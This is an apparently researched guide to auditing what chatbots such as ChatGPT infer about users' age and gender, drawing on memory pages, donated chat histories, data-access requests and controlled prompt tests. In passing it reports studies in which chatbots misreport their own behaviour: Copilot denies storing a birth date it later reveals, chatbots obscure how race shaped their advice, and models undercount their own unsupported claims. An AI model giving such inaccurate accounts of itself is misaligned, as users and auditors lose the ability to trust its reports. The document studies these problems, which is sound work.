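When saved memories launched in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote them during conversations and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a second method, added in April 2025, that uses a background process to pick out details from past chats that might be useful later. The software developer Simon Willison explained in 2025 that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations and inserted it into every new one. In June 2026, OpenAI began moving users to a system built on the background process. The text they can read is a summary of that process's output.

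The memory page is under Settings, then Personalization, then Memory. Depending on the account, it shows either the newer summary or the older list of separate entries, and some users can switch between them. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary "may omit details", including some that are less relevant or unsuitable for it. An auditor should record which version each participant copied, because a gender missing from the summary is even weaker evidence that ChatGPT did not infer one than a gender missing from the list.

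### Coding the entries

Participants report their age and gender first, then paste their memory page into a form. Some will want to remove lines before sending it because saved memories can contain sensitive information. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 entries from 766 users and found drug dosages and a database password among them. The form should ask people to replace each deleted line with "removed" so that the auditor doesn't mistake a deletion for a sign that the chatbot made no inference.

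A coder then gives each entry one code for age and one for gender: *stated* if the entry contains that attribute, *implied* if a reader could work it out with an extra assumption, and *silent* otherwise. The first entry below comes from *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), where Zaman and Hoque replaced the real details with invented ones. The other two entries come from Garimella. The self-reports are made up.

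| Entry | Code | Self-report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer who "is 52 years old" | Age stated | 52 | Age matches |
| "User's wife Maria is pregnant with their second child" | Gender implied | Man | Consistent, but not a match |
| "User is building a React app with TanStack Query" | Silent on both | Woman, 29 | No value to score |

The second entry doesn't count as a match because the coder, not ChatGPT, inferred "man" from the mention of a wife, and a woman can have a wife too. Counting the entry as a guess of "male" would repeat the mistake of counting "nursing" in the ad topics as a guess of "female". Entries that only imply an age or gender belong in a separate count, outside the accuracy figures.

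Pronouns are easy to overlook. One participant in the study by Dash and colleagues asked for cheap meals that would provide more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that the user wanted to improve "his energy levels". If the participant had never disclosed a gender, "his" is a gender inference, and the coder should mark it as stated. This rule works less well in languages such as Portuguese or Italian, where the ordinary word for "user" can be masculine whatever the person's gender.

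The coder also has to check whom each entry describes. In Garimella's data, 703 entries identified somebody other than the user, and some gave the names and ages of children. A script that searches for "years old" would record a child's age as the user's. Entries can also describe fictional characters. One user asked ChatGPT to give somebody a more interesting job than travel writer, and ChatGPT saved the new job, creative director for a fashion brand, as if it were real. Ages also go out of date, so the coder should compare a saved age with the participant's age when ChatGPT wrote the entry, if the page shows a date.

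Every stated age or gender then needs a second code for its source. The auditor searches the participant's conversations and custom instructions for a disclosure, and only an entry without one can count as an inference. Suppose ChatGPT's memories include a gender for 60 of 200 participants. Of those 60, 50 had disclosed their gender in their conversations, and nine of the other ten entries are correct. Coverage for inferred gender is then 5%, and accuracy when shown is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 60% to 98%. If the 50 disclosed genders are all correct, scoring all 60 together would give 98%, but that figure would mostly measure how accurately ChatGPT copied what participants had told it.

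The search will miss some disclosures. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it, so an entry can outlast the conversation in which the user said "I'm a woman". ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The form should include questions about both, and an entry that might have come from either should count as "source unknown".

### What donated histories show

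Dash and colleagues had most of the material for such an audit. Their 80 participants obtained their ChatGPT histories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and donated them. The files contained the messages ChatGPT sent to an internal tool called "bio" whenever it saved a memory, so the researchers could trace each memory to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the participants.

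Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a request to remember something, based on a search for words such as "remember" and "save". ChatGPT apparently created the other 96% without being asked. Zaman and Hoque used a similar search on 7,051 entries from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that 95% were unrequested. Garimella used a language model to label the entries and got 99.4%. The last two analyses both cover 766 users and appear to use the same donated data, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

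An unrequested entry isn't necessarily an inference. If a user writes "I'm 34, which exercises should I do?" and ChatGPT saves "User is 34" unasked, it has recorded an age the user disclosed. To separate inferences from disclosures, Dash and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-4o judge how well each participant's messages supported each entry. It rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. At most, about 470 of the 2,050 entries went beyond what the users had said. The true number is probably lower, because GPT-4o was not given uploaded files. For example, it rated an entry with a user's name as unsupported, but the name may well have been in a file attached to a request for a cover letter.

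The paper's abstract instead emphasises that 84% of memories are "directly grounded in user context". That figure is based on how many words a memory shares with the user's messages, which is a poor test for inference. For example, when a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", the chatbot saved the memory "User likes Nirvana". It took the band's name from the request but guessed that the user likes the band.

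GPT-4o also classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it. This figure is rough because the model agreed with the human coders only 74% of the time on average in a check of 100 entries. The categories included names, addresses and economic or social identity, but there was no separate category for age or gender. The paper therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT's memories contain a user's age or gender. It also doesn't compare the memories with the ages and genders that participants reported, although the researchers had both sets of data.

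Zaman and Hoque come closer to a count. Their model put 1,805 of 7,051 entries, about a quarter, in a category for age, gender or occupation given as background to a health question. But it rated all but 1,291 entries as containing no personal health data, while assigning 2,899 to one of the health categories. Those results can't both be right. Many of the 1,805 entries may also be about occupation rather than age or gender.

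### What the memory page leaves out

Participants can copy only what a chatbot displays. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how much that leaves out by giving chatbots facts and then looking for them. The study used two invented people with 83 personal attributes each, from gender and birth date to blood type and pets. In June and July 2026, a script played these people on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. It mentioned their attributes during ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email, and never asked the chatbot to remember anything.

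The researchers then deleted the chat histories but kept the memories. They looked for each attribute on the memory page and asked the chatbot about it directly, for example, "Do you remember my gender?" They had chosen unusual values so that a chatbot could rarely guess the right one. The users had stated every attribute, so the results measure storage rather than inference.

The table shows how many of the 83 attributes each method found. The last column also includes attributes the chatbot mentioned when the researchers asked in general terms what it remembered.

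| Chatbot | On the memory page | Given in answer to specific questions | Gap, in percentage points | Found by any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 59 | 31.3 | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 25 | 30.1 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 29 | 34.9 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 21 | 0.0 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 40 | 9.6 | 49 |

Across the five chatbots, the memory pages displayed 86 attributes, about half as many as the 174 that specific questions drew out and 42% of the 203 found by any method. The average gap between the pages and the questions is between 17 and 18 attributes per chatbot, or 21.2% of the 83 attributes. Jarin and colleagues summarise this gap as 20%, but their abstract could be misread as saying that the pages reveal only about 20% of what the chatbots store, and the body of the paper wrongly says that they reveal 20% less than the total stored.

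Claude's page was missing five of the 26 attributes found by any method, even though its gap was zero. Gemini's zero in the first column may be out of date, because Google now describes a memory summary that users can open.

Part of the gap may come from chat histories that the companies had not finished deleting, rather than from a hidden memory. In another part of the study, the researchers also deleted the memories and waited 48 hours, and ChatGPT still gave the right value in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions. OpenAI acknowledges that deletions take time to propagate, and when a user turns off the use of past chats, it may take up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT remembered from them. The source hardly matters to an auditor, since either way ChatGPT had information about the user that the memory page didn't display, but it matters more to anyone who accuses a company of keeping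 a secret profile.

After the ordinary conversations, gender was apparently among the attributes that none of the three methods could get from ChatGPT, although the invented users had stated it. Copilot denied storing a user's birth date when the researchers asked directly, then gave it in answer to a more manipulative prompt.

An auditor could ask participants to put such questions to their own chatbots, but should have them ask several times. ChatGPT gave the right value in only 35% of its answers to specific questions, although it revealed 71% of the attributes at least once. Unusual values can't be used to rule out lucky guesses about gender, since a chatbot that says "female" at random will often be right. A chatbot might also infer the user's gender on the spot from a memory about a wife called Maria, in which case its answer would be an elicited guess rather than a stored value.

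### What exports and access requests return

A data export seems to be an alternative to the memory page, since it comes from the company's own records. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes two ways to get one, a button in ChatGPT's settings and a request through the company's privacy portal. The file can take up to seven days to arrive. If participants use the settings button, the download link expires after 24 hours, so they need a reminder to check their email.

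The export file contains the user's chats and "other relevant account data". OpenAI's instructions mention neither memories nor the age category that users can see in their settings. A birth date in the file would be something the user disclosed, because OpenAI's European privacy policy lists it among the account information that users provide. The donated histories show that exports used to include memories, but Zaman and Hoque report that, to the best of their knowledge, the current export does not. They also found no memory field in their own exports from Claude and Gemini. An audit of memories therefore has to get the memories from the memory page, but it still needs the export to search the conversations for disclosures.

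People in the EU can also use Article 15 of the GDPR to request a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. The company must provide it, along with its purposes for processing the data, the recipients and, for data it got elsewhere, any available information about the source. It normally has a month to reply and can take two more for complex requests.

European regulators and courts treat inferences as part of the personal data that people can request. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, says in its guidelines on the right of access that people can obtain data inferred from other data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a request to the Austrian credit agency CRIF, that personal data includes information produced by processing, such as an assessment of creditworthiness. A predicted gender attached to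 an account would seem to fit this definition. The court also held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully. California's attorney general reached a similar conclusion about inferences under the state's privacy law in 2022, but noted that companies need not reveal trade secrets.

Article 20 gives people a separate right to take their data to another service, but it covers only data they provided. Regulators interpret that to include records of a person's activity but not inferences drawn from those records. A download designed to comply with Article 20 can therefore lawfully leave out an inferred gender, while a reply under Article 15 should include it. Participants should cite Article 15 and ask for "any age, age range or gender that you have predicted or derived about me, with its date and source".

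Auditors can test whether OpenAI's reply is complete by checking it for the age category shown in the participant's settings. If the category is missing, OpenAI has left out at least one value that may be an inference, so the absence of a gender shows very little. If the category is there, the absence of a gender is somewhat better evidence that OpenAI has none on file.

### How much a missing entry shows

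If a woman pastes a ChatGPT memory page that doesn't mention her gender, ChatGPT may still have inferred it. It might have done so while editing her cover letter and used the inference in its reply without saving it. It might have saved the inference but left it out of the summary, much as Google's settings page left out something that affected which ads people saw. Or she may have deleted the entry herself.

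A blank memory page is stronger evidence that ChatGPT made no inference if ChatGPT usually saves its inferences there. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that ChatGPT inferred a participant's gender. If ChatGPT saves one in ten of the genders it infers, finding none on the page lowers that probability only to 47%. If it saves half of them, the probability falls to 33%.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often ChatGPT's memory page displays a gender that ChatGPT has inferred. An auditor can get a rough upper limit by opening test accounts, stating a gender in ordinary conversation on each, and counting how many memory pages display it. This gives an upper limit because an inferred gender is probably less likely to appear than a stated one. If only four of 40 pages display the stated gender, a blank page doesn't show that a user never told ChatGPT her gender, let alone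 that ChatGPT never inferred it.

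## Testing what a model can guess from donated conversations

A participant's conversations may contain many clues to her gender even if her memory page doesn't mention it. An auditor who has her exported history can measure how much those clues reveal by giving her messages to a language model and asking it to guess. Because the auditor elicited the guess, it supports the claim that a model *could infer* her gender from what she wrote, but none of the stronger claims.

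The approach goes back to *Beyond Memorization* (2023), in which Staab and colleagues had language models infer personal attributes from public Reddit profiles. Applying it to chatbots was harder because the available collections of chatbot conversations lacked the facts about users needed to check a guess, as Wang, Taft and colleagues pointed out in *Beyond PII* (2025). Data donation supplies both the conversations and these facts.

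### From export to score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Participants report their age and gender, then donate their exported history.
2. The auditor keeps the messages that participants wrote and discards the chatbot's replies, which may repeat a name or an age from a saved memory.
3. A filter removes every message in which a participant states their age or gender.
4. A language model reads the remaining messages and names an age band and a gender.
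5. A script compares the guesses with the self-reports.

It helps if the model also lists the messages behind each guess, because a person auditing it could then check whether a supposed guess was really a disclosure that the filter missed. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that does this for exported ChatGPT histories. The tool first extracts facts that the user stated, then draws conclusions from them and links each conclusion to the messages it came from. The 18 users in the study saw conclusions about themselves and rated 215 of them for qualities such as relevance and intrusiveness.

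### What Llama guessed about 1,057 people

Zaman and Garimella followed the five steps in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected complete ChatGPT histories through the crowdworking platform Clickworker in February 2026. After dropping people with ten or fewer messages, they had 1,057 users: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. Participants gave their age in a survey. Their gender came from Clickworker's records, which allowed only male and female, so the study cannot show how the model treats non-binary people.

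Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, made the guesses. Because anyone can download it, researchers can run it on their own computers instead of sending donated conversations to another company. The prompt described it as "an expert demographic predictor" and told it to write two or three sentences of reasoning, followed by a label from a fixed list. The model guessed 20 times for each person and attribute, first from the earliest 5% of the messages, then from the earliest 10%, and so on up to the whole history.

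The paper's counts and percentages are enough to reconstruct the gender results for the whole histories:

| | Guessed female | Guessed male | No valid label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 181 | 165 | 14 | 360 |
| Men | 56 | 623 | 18 | 697 |

The model correctly labelled 804 of the 1,057 people, or 76%, compared with 66% for a rule that always answers "male". It was right about 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It labelled 46% of the women as men, rather than the half reported in the paper's abstract, because 14 women got neither label. Zaman and Garimella count all 32 people without a valid label as errors.

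Their main measure is weighted F1. The F1 score for one group is

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (labels given + people in the group)

The model labelled 237 people female, so the F1 for women is 2 × 181 / (237 + 360), or 0.61. For men it is 2 × 623 / (788 + 697), or 0.84. Weighting these scores by the 360 women and 697 men gives the published average of 0.76. Always guessing "male" would give an F1 of 0.80 for men, zero for women and a weighted average of 0.52.

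Weighted F1 depends heavily on the mix of people in the sample. Of the Indian participants, 212 also donated their Google and YouTube histories, and 174 of them were men. The model's weighted F1 for gender from this group's ChatGPT histories was 0.88, but the increase from 0.76 may partly reflect the high share of men.

| | Women right | Men right | Balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 | Weighted F1 of "always male" |
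|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,057 participants | 50% | 89% | 70% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Indian group of 212 | 53% | 97% | 75% | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The model recognised women in the Indian group hardly more often than women in the full sample. The small number of women also undermines the comparison between platforms. Google searches scored 0.90 and ChatGPT conversations 0.88, but the rounded figures imply that the whole difference comes from three women, since the model recognised 23 of the 38 women from their searches and 20 from their chats.

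Zaman and Garimella also conclude that a model needs very little text to identify someone's gender. For at least half of the men it got right, the guess was correct from the first 5% of messages and stayed correct. A program that always answered "male" would also be right about every man from the start, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. For the women it got right, the median was 20% of messages, and more text did little to help it identify the others. The model recognised 46% of women from a quarter of their messages, 51% from half and 50% from all of them. If too little text had caused the errors, longer histories should have reduced them more.

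### Age, and the reasons the model gave

The model did worse on age. It chose among four bands and put 52% of people in the right one, compared with 40% for always answering 25–34. Its weighted F1 was 0.51. XGBoost, a conventional classifier that the researchers trained on features such as word frequencies, writing style and topics, scored 0.48. XGBoost had the advantage of learning from other donors' ages, but the result still suggests that the language model found little that simpler statistics would have missed. The language model's lead was larger on gender, where it scored 0.76 to XGBoost's 0.64.

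Recall fell with age, from 69% for people aged 18–24 to 51% for those aged 25–34 and 35% for those aged 35–44. The model recognised none of the 59 people aged 45 or over (95% Wilson interval 0–6%). It also missed all 18 people of that age in the Indian group, whether it was given their chats, searches or YouTube histories. Since the youngest band started at 18, these results don't show how well a model could separate minors from adults, which ChatGPT's age category requires.

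The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations, 200 each for gender, age and country, to find out what it relied on. Linux, programming and finance repeatedly appeared as reasons for guessing "male". Modern software appeared as a reason for guessing a younger age band, even when people over 45 were discussing 3D modelling programs. The errors fit these stereotypes, since the model labelled 165 women as male but only 56 men as female.

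Still, a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. A better test would be to delete the technical messages from those 165 women's histories and ask the model again. If many labels changed to "female", the topics had influenced the original labels. If few did, the explanations were misleading, or the model was choosing "male" for some other reason.

The prompt may have contributed. It told the model to use its "own internal knowledge", which encourages generalisations about who codes and who cooks. The sample answer for gender ended in "Gender: Male", and the one for age ended in "18-24". Nobody knows whether these samples influenced doubtful cases, but an auditor can easily check by rerunning the same histories with a different sample answer.

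### Disclosures that get past the filter

If a history still contains "as a mother", a correct guess of "female" shows only that the model can recognize a stated gender. The test therefore depends on how well the filter removes such statements, and Zaman and Garimella give no error rate for theirs.

They also used Llama as the filter, instructing it to flag messages in which users revealed their own age, gender, family role, religion or background. For example, it was meant to flag "I am a single mom of two" but not "How do I pay my loan?". They argue that using the same model for filtering and guessing ensures that the guesser has no knowledge the filter lacks. But the filter judged messages one at a time, while the guesser read them together, and a hint that looks harmless alone may reveal the user's age or gender when combined with another. The sample answer in the gender prompt even cites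 the user's "experience as a father", the kind of detail the filter should have removed.

Even a small error rate matters when histories are long, and the donors in this study had written roughly a thousand messages each. If a woman mentions her gender in ten messages and the filter catches each with a probability of 95%, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About four in ten such women would still have at least one disclosure in their history.

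The filter may also have removed too much. The paper reports that 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, and apparently these are the messages the filter flagged. Only 1.5% of them were mainly about age and 0.3% mainly about gender. If the filter deleted a third of what people wrote, including much about their jobs and habits, it removed legitimate clues along with the disclosures. The published scores could therefore be too high or too low.

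An auditor needs to set rules for some cases before running the filter. In Portuguese, a woman writes "estou cansada" for "I'm tired" and a man writes "estou cansado", so one letter can reveal the gender of a Brazilian user who never meant to mention it. A name at the end of a cover letter can do the same. The paper is unclear on whether the guesser saw names. Its methods section describes the name-finding software, which handled only English, as a way to measure disclosures, while other passages describe it as part of the cleaning. An auditor could report separate scores for each language, and for histories with and without names.

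Two checks would show how often the filter misses a disclosure. First, the auditor can plant known disclosures, such as "as a dad" or "now that I'm 52", in a sample of histories and count how many the filter misses in each language. Second, after the model has guessed, a person can read the messages it listed as its reasons. If ten of 100 correct guesses rest on a disclosure, for example, the auditor should delete those messages, have the model guess again, and publish both scores. Checking only the correct guesses would bias the result, so the same person should also read the reasons for the wrong ones.

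An audit only needs to remove outright statements of a user's age or gender, because the model is supposed to guess from the clues that remain. Removing every clue would also be hard. Wang and colleagues asked 240 people in the United States to rewrite short texts so that a model could no longer infer a particular attribute, and the participants succeeded in only 28% of cases. ChatGPT did better at the same task, while a specialised privacy tool did worse.

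### What a forced choice hides

The gender prompt in Zaman and Garimella's study offered only "Male" and "Female", with no "Unknown" option like the one on Google's settings page. The 32 people without a valid label are therefore cases in which the model failed to follow instructions, and their number doesn't measure how often it was unsure.

The model could have recognised far fewer than 76% of people and produced the same results. With the 32 left out, the results fit a model that recognised 44% of the women and 44% of the men, and guessed for the rest, answering "male" 85% of the time. It would be right about 92% of the men (44%, plus 85% of the remaining 56%) and 52% of the women (44%, plus 15% of the remaining 56%), which are the rates in the data. The model may not have worked this way, but a forced-choice test cannot rule it out.

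Some models name a gender even when they have nothing to go on. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no personal details, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked who had written them. Nobody could know, so the right response was to decline. GPT-4.1 Mini named a gender for 210 of the questions, and about three-quarters of its answers were "male". Llama-3.3-70B, the model that guessed from the donated histories, named one for at least 169. GPT-5 almost always declined, although the prompt had not offered that option. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so an auditor should repeat the test with the model in use. Its rate of correct guesses for men means little unless it is clearly higher than the rate at which it answers "male" to neutral questions.

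Panda and colleagues then added "Unknown" to the instructions, and guesses about gender almost disappeared. But the new prompt also told the models not to make assumptions based on stereotypes, so either change could have caused the drop. An auditor can separate their effects by testing the prompt with neither change, each one alone, and both. The warning makes sense in an audit of how a careful model behaves, but it would interfere with measuring what somebody could extract from the conversations, because a person who wants to profile users would leave it out.

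If the prompt offers "unknown" as an answer, it also needs to define it, since one model may use it whenever it has any doubt and another only when it has no evidence at all. The prompt could read: "Answer female, male, non-binary or unknown. Answer unknown if you think your best guess has less than an 80% chance of being right." The model may be bad at estimating that chance, but the auditor can check this against the self-reports. The prompt should include "non-binary" if participants could choose it.

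Running the forced version and the version with "unknown" on the same histories shows the effect of the extra option. In an invented example with 400 participants, the model labels 300 correctly when it has to choose. With "unknown" available, it names a gender for 220 and gets 198 of them right. Its accuracy when it gives an answer rises from 75% to 90%, while its coverage falls from 100% to 55%. If the model gave those 220 people the same labels both times, its forced guesses for the other 180 were right in 102 cases, or 57%, which is probably not much better than its default.

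### Varying the wording

A model may pick an option because it comes first, or change its answer when the question changes slightly. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, dealt with this by asking several versions of each multiple-choice question and rotating the order of the answers. They then averaged the probability that the model gave each option across the versions. They avoided open questions because models may refuse, hedge or answer with something that isn't on the list.

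An auditor with a downloadable model can do the same, and can use the averaged probabilities as another way to handle uncertainty. If no option reaches 80% for a person, the auditor records the inference as missing, and can show how coverage and accuracy change with a threshold of 70% or 90%. Many chatbots display only their answer, so the auditor has to count answers instead. Three wordings with four orders each make 12 questions per history. One possible rule is to record "female" if nine of the 12 answers are "female", and "unknown" if the answers split 7–5.

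The auditor should fix that rule and the wordings along with the other scoring rules, since the most accurate of a dozen prompts may be ahead by luck. The same is true of the best of several models. Zaman and Garimella chose Llama after testing four models on 100 guesses per attribute. Llama got 76 genders right and the runner-up got 71, a gap that could easily be chance. Choosing the model and prompt on histories excluded from the final score keeps this luck from inflating the result.

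### Asking the chatbot itself

Even a perfect test with Llama would not show what ChatGPT does. ChatGPT runs on different models, which may guess better or refuse to guess, and it doesn't normally read someone's entire history to guess their gender. The Llama results show what anyone who obtained the histories could work out, which is the privacy risk Zaman and Garimella set out to measure.

An auditor could instead ask participants to open their own ChatGPT account and type "Am I a man or a woman?" This tests the right product, but the question still prompts a guess that the model might not otherwise have made. The auditor also can't filter out statements in which participants disclosed their gender, because the reply may draw on saved memories, custom instructions and old conversations.

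A model that refuses to guess a user's group may still have inferred it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran scripted conversations with three small open models. The simulated user mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with a particular group, without naming the group. The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers when asked directly, for example "What is my gender?", but measurements inside the models shifted towards many of the stereotyped groups, including women and men. Sometimes a model would not repeat what the user had told it at the start, so a refusal also doesn't prove that the user disclosed nothing.

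Less direct questions can get around the refusal. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, one of the models wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about the user at a festival "from my culture." An auditor could ask for a short story with the user as the main character and record the pronouns. This would still elicit a guess, though, because the story needs a pronoun.

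Participants might also ask a chatbot about its past assumptions, such as "Did you assume I was a woman when you edited my letter?" Chatbots' answers to such questions are unreliable. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked popular chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods to users who had revealed or hinted at their race. The recommendations shifted towards places with more people of that race, but when the researchers asked whether race had influenced them, the replies obscured its effect. The study covered only race, and newer models may answer more accurately.

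The errors can also go in the opposite direction. In *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), 12 models wrote texts such as dating profiles and gift suggestions for 150 invented people, given three facts about each. Each model then marked the claims about the person in its own text that the facts didn't support. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged the texts independently, and it agreed with a human on whether a claim was unsupported in 95% of a sample of 400 claims.

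| Model | Unsupported claims, by its own account | Unsupported claims, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 39% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58% | 43% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that the models reporting the fewest unsupported claims of their own tended to make the most. The study had only 12 models, and the 95% interval for the correlation (−0.90 to +0.06) includes zero, so this is uncertain. A safer conclusion is that a model's own count can be far too low or somewhat too high, and that auditors shouldn't use such counts to rank chatbots. The claims covered many attributes, from hobbies to furniture, so the percentages are not error rates for age or gender.

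In the same study, the researchers also asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts, and the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers incorrect. The same models filled their profiles and letters with unsupported claims, partly because some of the tasks, such as describing the person's flat, called for invention. A chatbot that replies cautiously to "What can you tell about me?" may therefore still assume a great deal when it performs a task. Comparing the answers it gives to different users is a separate test.

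If an auditor does ask the deployed chatbot, participants should all paste the same question into a new conversation, repeat it in several wordings, and copy every reply in full. A coder can then sort the replies by whether the chatbot names one gender, names several, says it doesn't know, or declines to discuss it. Participants in a hurry may confuse the last two, so the coder needs the full text. The auditor can also ask the question on unused accounts to find the chatbot's default answer. If ChatGPT answers "a man" on 70% of them, a correct answer on a man's account is weak evidence that it learned anything from his conversations.

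## Detecting guesses that appear only in a chatbot's answers

Of the five places where a guess can be found, an answer is the hardest to audit because it contains no stated age or gender to check against the user's self-report. For example, if ChatGPT advises a nurse to explain the career break in her cover letter, it may have guessed that she is a woman, or it may give that advice to everyone with a career break. Her self-reported gender doesn't help an auditor decide which.

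A chatbot's guess can also be uncertain and change during a chat. Chen, Wu and colleagues built a display of what Llama 2, an open model, seemed to infer about its user, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Each attribute began as "unknown". The display then gave a percentage for the most likely category and updated it during the chat. If the display shows 60% "female" after the second message and 85% after the sixth, an auditor has no single guess to compare with the user's self-report.

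### Identical inputs, different users

A chatbot can respond only to what reaches it. Let *X* stand for everything it receives, including the conversation, saved memories, account data and, in a voice chat, the sound of the user's voice. Let *R* be its answer and *S* the user's self-reported gender. Since *S* can affect *R* only through *X*, it adds nothing once *X* is known:

p(*R* | *X*, *S*) = p(*R* | *X*)

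A woman and a man whose inputs are identical have the same chance of getting any particular answer. The answers they get may still differ, because a chatbot's wording is usually partly random.

The answers women get as a group depend on the inputs that women provide:

p(*R* | *S* = woman) = Σ p(*R* | *X* = *x*) × p(*X* = *x* | *S* = woman)

The sum covers every possible input *x*. For men, only the last term changes. Women and men therefore get different answers on average only if they provide different inputs and the chatbot answers those inputs differently. The chatbot may answer them differently because it guesses gender from them, but the formula also holds for a chatbot that never guesses gender.

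For example, suppose Anna and Ben are accountants with the same qualifications, and each asks a chatbot what salary to request. Anna has been chatting about her job search and has mentioned that she plays netball. Ben has been planning a luxury holiday and has mentioned rugby. The table compares two imaginary chatbots, one that reacts to the topic of the chat and one that guesses the user's gender from the sport.

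| Chat before the salary question | Chatbot that reacts to the topic | Chatbot that guesses gender |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's: job search, netball | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Ben's: luxury holiday, rugby | $62,000 | $62,000 |
| Anna's, with "netball" changed to "rugby" | $60,000 | $62,000 |

An auditor can't tell the chatbots apart using only the first two rows and the self-reports. The third row distinguishes them, and producing it required editing Anna's chat but no further information about her.

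More participants wouldn't help. If 40% of women and 20% of men had been discussing a job search, the chatbot that reacts to the topic would recommend an average of $61,200 to women and $61,600 to men. This $400 gap would be statistically significant in a large enough survey, even though the chatbot doesn't infer gender.

The auditor can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real guess. A chatbot that assumes every nurse is a woman, and advises them all accordingly, treats male and female nurses alike. The auditor would find no link between nurses' gender and the advice they receive, even though a guess about gender shaped every answer.

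Auditors can also keep the visible conversation the same for every participant. Suppose 200 women and 200 men paste the same anonymous cover letter into their own accounts, and the chatbot advises 60% of the women and 45% of the men to explain the career break. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Because the text was identical, the gap must come from other inputs, such as memories, custom instructions or a profile. If the gap disappears when participants repeat the test with memory and custom instructions switched off, one of them probably caused it. The auditor would then need to check whether the user had disclosed their gender there.

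### Topics and groups in real conversations

Two studies of the same collection of chats disagree about how much a user's identity affects a chatbot's answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 8,011 conversations between chatbots and people who reported their age, gender and other characteristics. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a question to the end of each conversation and had two open models answer it. The questions covered medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries, and the right answer never depended on who was asking.

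Both models answered many of the questions differently for women and men, and for Black and White users. In some areas, they did so on more than half of the questions. They also recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Kearney and colleagues attribute such differences to the models' hidden inferences about their users. But the women's conversations may also have covered different topics from the men's.

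In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) largely repeated the experiment with three other open models and added a second collection of 26,521 chats. They also found significant but small differences. In PRISM, the average salaries recommended to women and men differed by about $100. Across all the characteristics studied, the largest gap between groups was $571, while salaries recommended in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. On yes-or-no questions, no more than about 2.5 answers in 50 differed between groups.

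The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Kearney and colleagues picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, then counted those where they could detect any difference in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". With thousands of conversations, researchers can detect differences far too small to change many answers.

The 2026 study also compared pairs of PRISM users directly. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma, one of the models, recommended to the two users in each pair.

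| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group with the same topic got recommendations about $1,500 apart, so the study's 22 broad topic clusters leave most of the variation unexplained. Changing the topic widened that gap by between $173 and $184, whereas changing the group widened it by between $3 and $14. These increases are averages over all the characteristics, so they don't describe gender alone.

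Narrow topic categories explain more of the variation in salary recommendations than broad ones do. In the second collection, where most participants started from one of 560 set prompts, a statistical model accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's recommendations, and topics were its strongest predictors. Recommendations were higher for chats about luxury travel and lower for chats about budgets or job searches. Younger PRISM users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations.

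Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that topics are to some extent proxies for demographic groups, but adding topics to their statistical models weakened the influence of group membership by only about 14%. The language models saw only the conversation and the question, so any real influence that remained must have come through other features of the text, such as its style or finer differences in subject. The language models may have made a guess about the user as an intermediate step, but this analysis can't detect such a guess.

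### Changing one cue at a time

A paired-conversation test does with a real chatbot what the third row of Anna and Ben's table does on paper. For the nurse's cover letter, it could work as follows:

1. Write a base chat in which the user describes the job and the career break and asks how to improve the letter.
2. Make three versions that differ in one detail. The user captains a netball team in one, a rugby team in another and a swimming team in the third, which serves as the neutral control.
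3. Add two versions in which the user says "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man", to find out whether a known gender changes the advice.
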